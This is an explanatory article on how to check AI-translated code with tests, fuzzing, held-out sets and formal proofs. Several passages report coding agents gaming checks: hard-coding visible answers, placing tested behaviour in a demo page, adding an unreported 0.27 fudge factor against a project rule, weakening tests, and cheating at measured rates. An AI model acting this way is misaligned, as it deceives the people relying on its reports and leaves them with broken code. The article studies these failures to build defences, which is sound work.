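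Agents sometimes write such programs. In the *AgentSWE* benchmark (2026), coding agents build other agents and check their work on a few visible cases. Eleven runs scored 90 or more on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on *held-out* cases, which the builder neither saw nor received feedback from. One of the eleven had hard-coded the answers to its two visible cases, but hard-coding can't explain the whole gap. Among all the agents built from scratch, more than half of the held-out executions that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

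Passing tests become weaker evidence even if every repair is a proper fix. If a translation has 50 faults, each of which spoils a different 0.2% of inputs, it fails on 10% of inputs. A hundred random inputs will expose about nine of the faults. If the agent fixes those nine and reruns the same 100 inputs, they all pass, but the other 41 faults remain and the translation still fails on about 8.2% of inputs, nearly three times the supposed upper limit. The 100 inputs are no longer a fair sample of the code's errors, because the agent removed exactly the errors they exposed. A new set of 100 random inputs would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of missing all 41 remaining faults.

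Drawing new inputs in every round helps a great deal, but the loop still stops at the first clean round, meaning one with no failures. Suppose a translation fails on 3% of inputs and the agent's changes never alter that rate. Each round of 100 new inputs has about a 5% chance of being clean by luck, so the chance of at least one clean round in 20 is 62%. The remedy is to freeze the code after a clean round, test it on one more batch of new inputs, and report the result, whatever it is.

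### What fresh inputs can't fix

The lookup table fails on fresh inputs. If the function accepts any whole number up to a million, a random input will match one of the 100 stored ones only once in 10,000 draws on average. But fresh inputs from the same generator won't expose bugs in cases it never produces. If the generator for the wrapped index never draws a negative number, the agent never sees a failure on negative indices and has no reason to change how the code handles them.

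A weak property can do more harm inside a repair loop than outside it. For example, a test might check only whether the wrapped index lies between 0 and n − 1. The faulty C function fails this test because it returns −1 for i = −1 and n = 5. One quick repair is to add a line that changes any negative result to 0. The property then holds for every input that a generator could produce, so the test can no longer detect the fault, but the function returns cell 0 where the right answer is cell 4.

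Something similar happened in an experiment in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026). Two coding agents had to port a React table component to Angular, another web framework, as a reusable library. In six runs without access to the researchers' 222 differential tests, the agents' versions passed between 148 and 189 of them. In eleven other runs, the agents ran the tests while they worked, and their versions passed 221 or 222.

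However, the tests had to run on a demonstration page. In seven of the eleven runs, the agent put some of the tested behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into that page and left the library's own code for it unused or missing. One run produced no library at all, only a single file of 1,758 lines. The researchers confirmed the problem in another version by disabling the library's code for resizing columns, after which it still passed all 29 resizing tests. The instructions required reusable parts, but no test checked for them. With 18 runs and two agents, the study can't show how common this is, but the loop did improve the tested behaviour, often in ways that violated an untested requirement.

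### The factor of 0.27

In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising a coding agent, Claude Code, as it rebuilt part of a cosmology program in JAX over 12 working days. The original, a C program called CLASS-PT, predicts how galaxies cluster. The new version, CLAX-PT, has about 2,100 lines and calculates nine *power spectra*, curves that give the strength of clustering at each scale. The agent had reference results from CLASS-PT before it wrote any code, and the target was to match them within about 1%.

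Three spectra soon passed. The other six depend on the direction from which we observe the galaxies, and their errors ranged from 8% to 86%. The agent adjusted coefficients for 33 of the project's 57 sessions, and each change improved one spectrum but worsened another.

Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the clustering of matter, which later movements of matter have blurred. In these six spectra the blurring depends on the angle to the line of sight, but the agent's code blurred the ripple equally in all directions, so no set of coefficients could have worked. When Nguyen suggested in general terms that the design might be wrong, the agent defended it. After Nguyen named the missing physics, the agent redesigned the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to about 1–2%.

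Two spectra still missed the target. The agent put an adjustable multiplier on one term of the blurring formula and tried values between 0 and 1. At 0.27, all nine spectra agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1%, and the agent committed the change with every test passing. The project had a written rule against fudge factors, but the agent treated the multiplier as a free parameter of an existing formula and didn't report it as a breach.

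Nguyen asked what the multiplier corresponded to in the theory, or whether it came from the CLASS-PT source. It had no basis in either. An early step in the calculation was still blurring the ripple equally in all directions, and the multiplier partly made up for that. The agent moved this step into the existing loop over angles, which changed three lines, and removed the multiplier 50 minutes after it was introduced. All nine spectra then passed with no tuned parameter.

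Nguyen expects the factor would have given wrong predictions for any other *cosmology*, meaning any other set of values for quantities such as the density of matter. As a simplified example, suppose the right correction is x² and a program computes 0.3x instead. Both give 0.09 at x = 0.3, but at x = 0.33 the right answer is 0.109 and the program returns 0.099, which is 9% too low.

The project's rule to test at several cosmologies should have exposed this. Nguyen's explanation of why it didn't is not entirely consistent. Nguyen first says the factor passed because the tests used only the cosmology on which the agent had tuned it, but later adds that tests at several cosmologies had been active since the project began and were not what caught the factor. Those tests may have covered only some of the spectra or used cosmologies too close to the original. In the toy example, moving x from 0.3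 to 0.301 gives an error of only 0.3%, which would pass. Nguyen doesn't report the factor's actual errors at other cosmologies.

According to the later passage, the factor came to light when someone set it to 0 and reran the tests. Errors in the three simpler spectra then rose above 1%, which suggested that the number was compensating for a fault in the design. This check alone can't show whether a constant is legitimate, because setting a genuine one, such as the strength of gravity, to 0 would also make tests fail. Its main use is to make someone ask where the number came from. The agent answered that question correctly as soon as Nguyen asked it, so it would take little effort to ask it automatically whenever an agent introduces a new constant, as Nguyen proposes.

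### What the loop gains

Translating without feedback would usually give worse results, though it would avoid these problems. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of feedback on 50 C files, 30 of them from car software. Their system has a language model translate a file into Rust and then checks that the result compiles. A *fuzzing* tool then generates inputs for a fixed time and compares the two programs' outputs. If it finds a difference, the model receives the counterexample and tries again. If it finds none in that time, the translation counts as a success.

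| Attempts allowed | Files that compiled | Files that also passed fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% |
| 5 | 100% | 79% |

These figures are for GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. A file counts as a success if at least one of five complete runs succeeded. Nearly all the gain came from the first repair. Newer models did better on the first attempt but also gained the most from the first round of feedback.

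Part of the gain is real, because code that doesn't compile is useless. The rest is harder to judge, because the fuzzing that guided the repairs also decided which translations succeeded. Weiss and colleagues call a clean run a strong indication of equivalence, not a proof, and they point out that their functions were small (the files averaged 40 lines). Without a separate set of tests, we can't tell how many of the additional successes were correct and how many had bugs the fuzzer missed. Because the fuzzing has a fixed time limit, slow functions also get fewer tests than fast ones.

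For larger programs, feedback may decide whether there is a working translation at all. Detailed test failures helped Karten and colleagues' agent to finish HalfCheetah, although that comparison had other weaknesses. In the CLAX-PT project, Nguyen credits the agent with resolving ten of 15 recorded issues alone by working through test failures. (The appendix seems to count the introduction of the 0.27 factor as one of the ten.)

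*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering 118 projects translated between four pairs of languages. In its system, one agent studies the project, another plans the translation, a third translates, and a fourth, the validator, runs the tests and sends the failures back, for up to five rounds. The translations passed 86.5% of a set of tests that the agents had never seen. Without the validator, the pass rate fell by 30 percentage points. Removing the validator also removed a second agent's check of the translation, so the repair loop may not account for the whole drop. But because the tests were hidden, code couldn't score well on them just by fitting the visible ones, which makes this better evidence for repair loops than the C-to-Rust figures.

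### Who writes the tests?

Many teams have no hidden set of tests, only the original program's tests in the old language, so an agent has to translate those too. ReCodeAgent translated 1,484 tests, and its translated programs passed 98.1% of them. The translated tests were nearly perfect by automatic measures; for example, 99.3% made the same number of checks as the originals. But when two people examined 174 of them, with help from language models, they judged only 88% accurate.

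On the same projects, 28 of ReCodeAgent's own tests failed, compared with 103 of the 1,484 hidden ones. One project accounted for 57 of the 103 failures, and Ibrahimzada and colleagues show that at least one of its hidden tests was itself wrong because it passed an argument in the wrong form. In another project, a library for handling command-line options, all 381 of ReCodeAgent's tests passed but 21 hidden tests failed, so a team with only the translated tests would have seen no failures.

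ReCodeAgent has a separate validator because an agent responsible for both code and tests may relax a test instead of fixing the code. However, the separation is incomplete, because the translating agent also translates the tests, and when a test fails, it may change either the program or the test.

Much newer agents still produce weaker tests when they translate a suite. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, had three agents translate the test suites of 50 C++ projects into Rust, then planted small faults in the programs, as in mutation testing. The original suites caught 56% of the faults on average and the translated ones 49–51%. The translated suite caught fewer faults in 55% of projects, and in the worst case its score was almost 70% lower. Faults planted in C++ and Rust code can't match exactly, so small differences mean little,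 but this mismatch is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

Agents can also write tests from scratch, and on average these caught more planted faults than human-written suites did. But Pasternak and colleagues examined the records of 675 such runs and found bad expected results in 11% of them. Sometimes the agent recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong and wrote a test that required it anyway. In other cases it weakened a check until it no longer tested anything useful. A translation can pass tests like these while reproducing the original's mistakes or adding new ones.

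Property-based tests can also fail when the code is right. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) estimate that 30–58% of their agent's 984 reports on Python packages were false alarms. One false alarm was that the `LookupDict` class did not behave like Python's ordinary dictionary, though its maintainers had never intended it to. Even the two researchers who reviewed a sample of the reports often disagreed at first.

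When people read the reports, a false alarm wastes some of their time. In a repair loop, it prompts the translator to change code that works. A smaller share of failures should be false alarms in a new translation, because it probably contains more real bugs than a popular package that people have used for years. A failure in a translation is also easy to check by running the same property on the reference. If the reference fails too, either the property is wrong or the fault was already in the reference.

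A false alarm that nobody checks can lead the agent to change the wrong code. This happened during the development of HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into genetic data. DNA has two strands, and the developers had a check for whether the edited data came from both in reasonable balance. An early version of the check reported an imbalance caused by *downsampling*, which means analysing only a subset of the data. The agent responded by changing the graphics-processor code, although the fault was in the check.

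OpenAI's report doesn't explain exactly how downsampling caused the error, but small samples can easily cause one like it. If each piece of DNA is equally likely to come from either strand, eight or more out of ten will come from the same strand 11% of the time. A person might check the sample size before touching the program, but agents seem biased towards editing. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave agents tasks in which the correct fix was already in place, and they changed the correct code anyway on a large fraction of these tasks.

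### Defences and their costs

**Held-out tests** are the most direct defence. The team keeps some tests out of the loop and runs them after the code is final. If n random held-out tests all pass, the earlier bound of about 3/n on the failure rate applies again. The agent never sees these tests, so they stay independent of its repairs but can't help it make them. If one fails and the team shows it to the agent, the set has begun to influence the repairs, and the team needs a new set for the next version. New sets are easy to produce for a differential test, because the generator supplies inputs and the reference supplies answers. They take more work when people have to write the tests or collect the data.

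Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI had GPT-5.5 speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes. The agent worked with a dataset of 12 million DNA letters, and some of its early proposals gave data structures fixed sizes that suited that dataset. Shringarpure tested promising versions on 200 million letters of held-out artificial data and then on real human data. The best version was 25% faster on the artificial data but only 15% faster on the human data, so he would have overestimated the benefit if he had stopped at the artificial data.

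**New parameter points** catch constants that an agent has fitted to the tests, if they are far enough from the old points. More random draws around the same cosmology might never have exposed the factor of 0.27. The team has to run the reference at each new point, which can be slow for a large simulation, and someone has to know where its results are reliable.

**Separate authorship** means one agent writes the code and another writes or checks the tests. It adds to the cost of AI use, though this can be modest. ReCodeAgent's four agents together cost about $15 a project. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, so a different model or a person is a better choice for the most important tests.

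**Protected test files** stop the agent from passing by editing the tests. The team makes the files read-only and runs the suite that decides acceptance somewhere the agent can't write to. A person then has to approve legitimate changes to the tests, such as the one to Bun's test of deeply nested files. Protection doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test inputs. The risk depends heavily on the model. In the four newest reports in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of December 2026, the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen).

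The wording of the acceptance criterion may also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. This is a particular concern for ports like Bun's, where dozens of agents worked at once.

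**Human review of the tests** is the slowest defence, but it can catch problems that the others miss, including a faulty check like HelixForge's. In a later phase of their project, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review serious bug reports, which took an average of an hour per bug. At that rate, reviewing the 984 reports from the first phase would have taken about half a working year.

An agent can do some of the reviewing. In one run, Maaz and colleagues' agent noticed that its own test had passed only because the code around it suppressed every error. When the agent removed that code, the test exposed a real bug. But people did most of the checking in seven of the eight projects in OpenAI's report, and several of them had to keep improving the tests as new kinds of failure appeared. A reviewer with little time should start with the generators' ranges, the outputs the tests compare,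 the tolerances, and any expected value the agent has changed.

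## When can a proof replace the tests?

Tests cover only the inputs that someone or something tried, however well a team protects and reviews them. A *proof of equivalence* covers every input that meets its stated assumptions. Despite Rice's theorem, engineers and AI agents can write such proofs for many particular pairs of programs.

### One input in 4.3 billion

A 32-bit integer can be any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The smallest one has no positive counterpart in that range, so Java's `Math.abs` returns it unchanged. Python's integers can grow as large as necessary, so its `abs` returns 2,147,483,648. A translator that replaces one function with the other preserves the result for every 32-bit integer except −2,147,483,648.

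A test that draws integers uniformly produces that input about once in 4.3 billion draws, so a million tests have only a 0.02% chance of finding it. A generator biased towards boundary values does much better. If 5% of its draws come from a list of five values (the smallest integer, −1, 0, 1 and the largest integer), each draw has a 1% chance of exposing the difference, and 500 draws have a 99% chance. But the list only helps find faults at values that someone put on it.

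A *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, needs no list. It treats the input x as 32 unknown bits and looks for any x that makes the outputs differ. The reasoning amounts to this:

- If x is 0 or more, both functions return x.
- If x is negative, Python returns −x, and so does Java as long as −x is at most 2,147,483,647.
- The outputs can therefore differ only if −x is larger than that, which leaves x = −2,147,483,648.

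The solver reports that value as a counterexample. If the team excludes it, perhaps because no caller can supply it, the solver finds no other, which proves that the functions agree on the remaining 4,294,967,295 inputs. Testing every value would also be practical here. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for a function of two 64-bit integers, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, but a solver can often still prove that two such functions agree or find a counterexample.

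### Checking loops up to a limit

Loops are harder, because a solver needs a formula of fixed size and a loop may run any number of times. *Bounded model checking* writes out the body of each loop a fixed number of times and has the solver look for a failure within that many passes. *VERT* (2024) describes an early use of this method on AI translations into Rust:

1. A compiler turns the original program into WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can run, and a second tool turns that into Rust. The result is equivalent by construction but unreadable, so it serves only as the oracle.
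2. A language model writes a readable Rust version.
3. The system checks whether the two versions agree, using tests and then a bounded model checker.
4. If they don't, the model tries again.

With Claude 2, a model from 2023, 54% of the programs passed the differential tests and 42% passed the bounded check. The checker may have run out of time on some programs, so the gap doesn't show that 12% of the translations were wrong.

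A check that limits the number of passes through each loop can miss faults that appear only in later passes. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) allowed up to 14 passes when they reran VERT in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. One of the faults in the Kaizen study was a loop that filled only 128 of 768 columns. The first 14 columns are correct, so a check with that limit would not reach the fault.

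*RustAssure* (2025) runs the C original and its Rust translation on symbols instead of numbers and compares the formulas for their return values. Its language model produced Rust that compiled for 89.8% of the functions in five C projects, and 72% of those had equivalent formulas. *Heimdall* (2026) uses a symbolic equivalence check as the acceptance criterion for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Such checks can also run routinely. In a campaign to verify Rust's standard library, the Kani model checker runs more than 16,000 small checks each time someone changes the code, according to *Kani* (2026).

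### Proving each translation

*Translation validation* checks each translation separately, without trusting the translator. Kim and colleagues' tool, R2C2, does this without limiting the number of loop iterations. It proves *refinement*, which means the C program could also have done anything the Rust program can do. The reverse need not hold, because C leaves some results undefined. For example, C's `abs` has no defined result for the smallest integer, so a Rust version may do anything there and still be a correct translation.

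The procedure has four steps:

1. Compile both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share and that researchers have defined mathematically.
2. Have an AI agent match the inputs. For example, C may pass a list as an address and a length, while Rust passes a single object.
3. Have another agent write a proof in Rocq, a *proof assistant*, which is a system with a small core program that checks every step of a proof. The proof follows both programs and shows that their data keep representing the same values.
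4. Accept the proof only if Rocq does. If the agent thinks the translation is wrong, it must supply an input, and the system runs both programs on it.

For a loop, the agent has to find a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass. The proof then covers any number of passes, as a proof by induction covers every whole number.

Kim and colleagues tried this on AI translations of 519 C programs, which averaged 13 lines. R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, reported a counterexample for 26 and failed on seven. Only three of the counterexamples were real. In one of these, the C program stores the length of a text as a 32-bit integer, so it treats a text of 2³² + 3 characters as having three and processes only those. The Rust version goes through the whole text and crashes. A test would need more than four gigabytes of text to expose this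 difference. Many teams would accept the difference in the other two translations, which crash if the computer runs out of memory, where the C versions return a null pointer.

The 23 false alarms came from inputs for which C leaves the result undefined but the compiled code does something definite. In 20 of them, a whole number grew too large for its type. VERT and RustAssure each passed five of the 23, but only because neither had tried extreme values such as the largest 32-bit integer. VERT also reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct, but none was genuine. Many relied on impossible inputs, such as a list with the wrong length.

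On average, validating a translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91. That is cheap for a proof, though expensive for 13 lines of code.

### ForTress: proving the translation rules

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForTress*, spread the cost of proof by proving facts about reusable translation rules. Their system translates scientific programs from Fortran to Python and uses Lean, another proof assistant:

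1. A language model writes a rule, which consists of a Fortran pattern, the conditions under which the rule applies and the Python code to produce.
2. An ordinary program applies the rules. If none fits, it asks the model for a new rule.
3. The system runs the Fortran and Python versions on the same inputs and compares the results, including many intermediate values.
4. A language model states in Lean that the rule preserves the program's meaning, and tries to prove it. If it can't, it looks for a counterexample and sends the rule back for repair.
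5. Human experts check that the Lean definitions match the two languages and that each Lean statement matches its rule.

A proof can catch differences that random tests are likely to miss. Fortran's rounding function, ANINT, rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. NumPy's `np.round` rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The two functions agree on 1.5 and on every number that isn't exactly halfway between two integers, so a random decimal input will almost never reveal the difference. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for modelling materials, choosing the wrong function changed three results from −4 to 4.

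A rule that replaced Fortran's ANINT with `np.round` was rejected after Lean checked a proof that the two differ at 2.5. The repaired rule drops the fractional part, then moves the result one further from zero if the dropped part was at least a half. Lean checked a proof that this rule agrees with ANINT for every real number. Such checks are still needed with better models. In repeated trials on 50 snippets that use ANINT or its integer counterpart, Claude Opus 5.5 got an average of 34.5 wrong.

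Dai and colleagues collected 193 rules and 188 audit records, which give the status of each claim:

| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved from the stated assumptions | 80 |
| Proved under extra conditions | 41 |
| Beyond the Lean model, or dependent on outside code | 25 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

If the proof's extra conditions don't hold, the translated code can behave differently from the original. In Fortran, the section of a list from position 1 to position −1 is empty. Python counts negative positions from the end, so the translated section may contain elements. The proof for list sections applies only if both ends lie within the list, and something other than the proof has to guarantee that they do.

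The Lean proofs establish that many of the rules preserve meaning within simplified models of Fortran and Python that use exact numbers. Further theorems combine these rules into larger expressions and loops, including one complete loop that adds a multiple of one list to another. The remaining 67 records have no completed proof of correctness. The evidence that each Lean statement matches the Python code implementing its rule is human review, which took about a person-week. For floating-point results and for each package as a whole, the evidence is still that the tests pass.

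Dai and colleagues ran 17 benchmarks from 15 packages, in fields from climate to nuclear data. ForTress translated 1,015 of the 1,021 routines that the benchmarks reached, containing 105,631 lines of Fortran. Under the recorded settings, the outputs matched the original bit for bit on every test. For two packages, some tests matched only after the testers filled memory with zeros, because the original Fortran read values before setting them. ForTress's use of AI cost $960, compared with $1,721 when the same model translated the programs directly.

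Direct translation matched on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. Dai and colleagues credit the Lean proofs for the difference, but their diagnosis of the failures suggests other causes. Six of the seven failing routine calls came from tiny rounding differences in the compiler's mathematical functions, which a model with exact numbers can't represent, and the seventh remains unexplained. The other two benchmarks failed because of the unset values. The direct version also lacked the reusable rules and the human experts. Better evidence for the proofs is that 31 of the 121 proved records began with a counterexample that led to a repair.

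### What a proof can leave out

**The proved statement may be too weak.** In early 2026, Claude converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, to Lean. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Lean checked a proof that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This round-trip property has the same weakness as before, since two functions that return their input unchanged, without compressing it, would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't compare the new version with the C library. The evidence that they behave alike was that the new version passed the library's existing tests.

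**The program may include unproved parts.** In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude attack the Lean version with about 105 million generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code. But a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. Claude also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

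**The mathematical model may leave out rounding.** Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes translated ANINT as the floor of x + 0.5. In exact arithmetic, that formula is correct for every positive x. In float64, the largest number below 0.5 is about 0.49999999999999994, and adding 0.5 to it gives exactly 1 after rounding, so the formula returns 1 instead of 0. A Lean proof that used exact arithmetic and covered only positive numbers would miss this error. A proof doesn't need to model rounding if both programs perform the same operations in the same order. But a translation for a graphics processor usually changes the order, and proving that the results agree within a tolerance then requires a limit on the accumulated error.

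**The proof checker may have a bug.** Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. That is usually right, but Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a short, bogus proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. De Moura recommends checking important proofs with several independently written versions of the checker's core program.

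Program size is also an obstacle. Kim and colleagues also validated the reading and writing functions of an image library with 312 lines of C, and the agent needed 12.6 hours for one and 7 hours for the other. Files made this harder, because the proof fails if a translation reads a file all at once where the original read it in pieces, even though the data are the same. PokeJAX has about 180 times as many lines as that library, and a proof for it would also need mathematical models of TypeScript and JAX.

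### How well AI systems write verified code

A translation team could ask the AI to write the proof along with the code. *Vericoding* means producing both from a formal *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models of the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a system for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to a solver, while in Lean the model has to build more of it. The tasks also differ between the languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

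These scores are more than a year old, and AI systems have improved quickly. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, Bursuc and colleagues report a rise in the success rate from 68% to 96% in a year. In more recent work on other tasks, R2C2's agents proved 94% of their translations, and AI models in Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook without help. The developers estimate that translating and verifying all the statements by hand would have taken more than two and a half years. But a textbook of precise definitions is a much easier subject than a physics engine. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

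Specifications are a weak point. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of their specifications by hand and found a few that a trivial program could satisfy. AI systems are getting better at writing specifications. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid ones for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark. But someone still has to decide whether a specification that looks valid is the intended one. This is easier for translation, because the reference implementation can serve as the specification.

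### A verified model as the oracle

Amazon combines proof and testing in Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team first writes a simple version of each main component in Lean and proves facts about it. One such fact is that if any rule forbids a request, Cedar must deny it. The team writes the production version separately in Rust, then generates millions of random rules and requests and checks that the two versions give the same answers. The Lean version had 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of Rust, so it is much easier to read.

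The proof work exposed four bugs and the random tests exposed 21. In one of the four, a checking function never finished on certain inputs, which were so rare that the random tests had missed the bug. Of the 21, ten came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, and eight came from round-trip tests of the parser and formatter, which had no Lean model. The Lean model was sometimes wrong too, and in one case it rejected a valid internet address that the Rust code accepted.

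Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but the tools available in 2024 couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. They also considered running the Lean version in production, but few programmers know Lean and it lacks many libraries. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now requires the combined process before releasing a new version of Cedar. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million comparisons a night.

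The approach still depends on the generator. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in the generated rules were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, report that Cedar's handwritten generator took about six months to draft and has needed constant maintenance since. They built a Lean library for proving facts about generators, including how often they produce certain inputs. Frequency matters because a generator may be able to produce an input but almost never do so. For example, a generator that starts at 0 and repeatedly either stops or adds 1, with equal probability, can produce every whole number from 0 upwards, but it exceeds 30 only about once in 2 billion draws. For a new Cedar generator, Ng and colleagues proved that at least 27% of the generated schemas have a feature the developers wanted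 to test, provided the settings allow it.

A team translating old code could use a verified model in the same way. It would also compare the original code with the model, because otherwise the model might describe what the program should do rather than what it does.

### The case for each

De Moura, the chief architect of Lean, argues that proof gives a guarantee rather than just the confidence that comes from testing. An agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, but in his words, "A proof cannot be gamed." He thinks the main obstacle to using proofs was their cost, which AI is now reducing. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer such proven code to handwritten code.

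The claim about gaming holds only if the agent can't change what it has to prove. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Bursuc and colleagues had to search for this and other ways of cheating. R2C2 also forbids its agent to weaken the theorem and checks for added assumptions. These rules have the same purpose as making test files read-only.

The Cedar team defends testing as a practical balance. Programmers can write fast, ordinary Rust and use any library, and the tests run the code that customers will use. One comparison with the Lean model exposed a bug in a third-party IP address parser, which the team eventually replaced. Amazon has found testing necessary even with a proof. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how the company's engineers replaced a Java system with a proven one. Throughout development, they ran comparison tests, eventually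 on 10¹⁵ production samples, to make sure that the specification matched the Java system's actual behavior.

A proof can reasonably replace the random tests for a small function that works on whole numbers and calls no outside code, such as the wrapped index or a rule for calculating damage in a Pokémon battle. HalfCheetah's contact forces, computed in float32 by repeated approximation, are a poor candidate for now. Even if every function in a simulator had a proof, the team would still need rollouts to check the parts the proofs rely on but don't cover, including the compiler, the libraries and the graphics processor.
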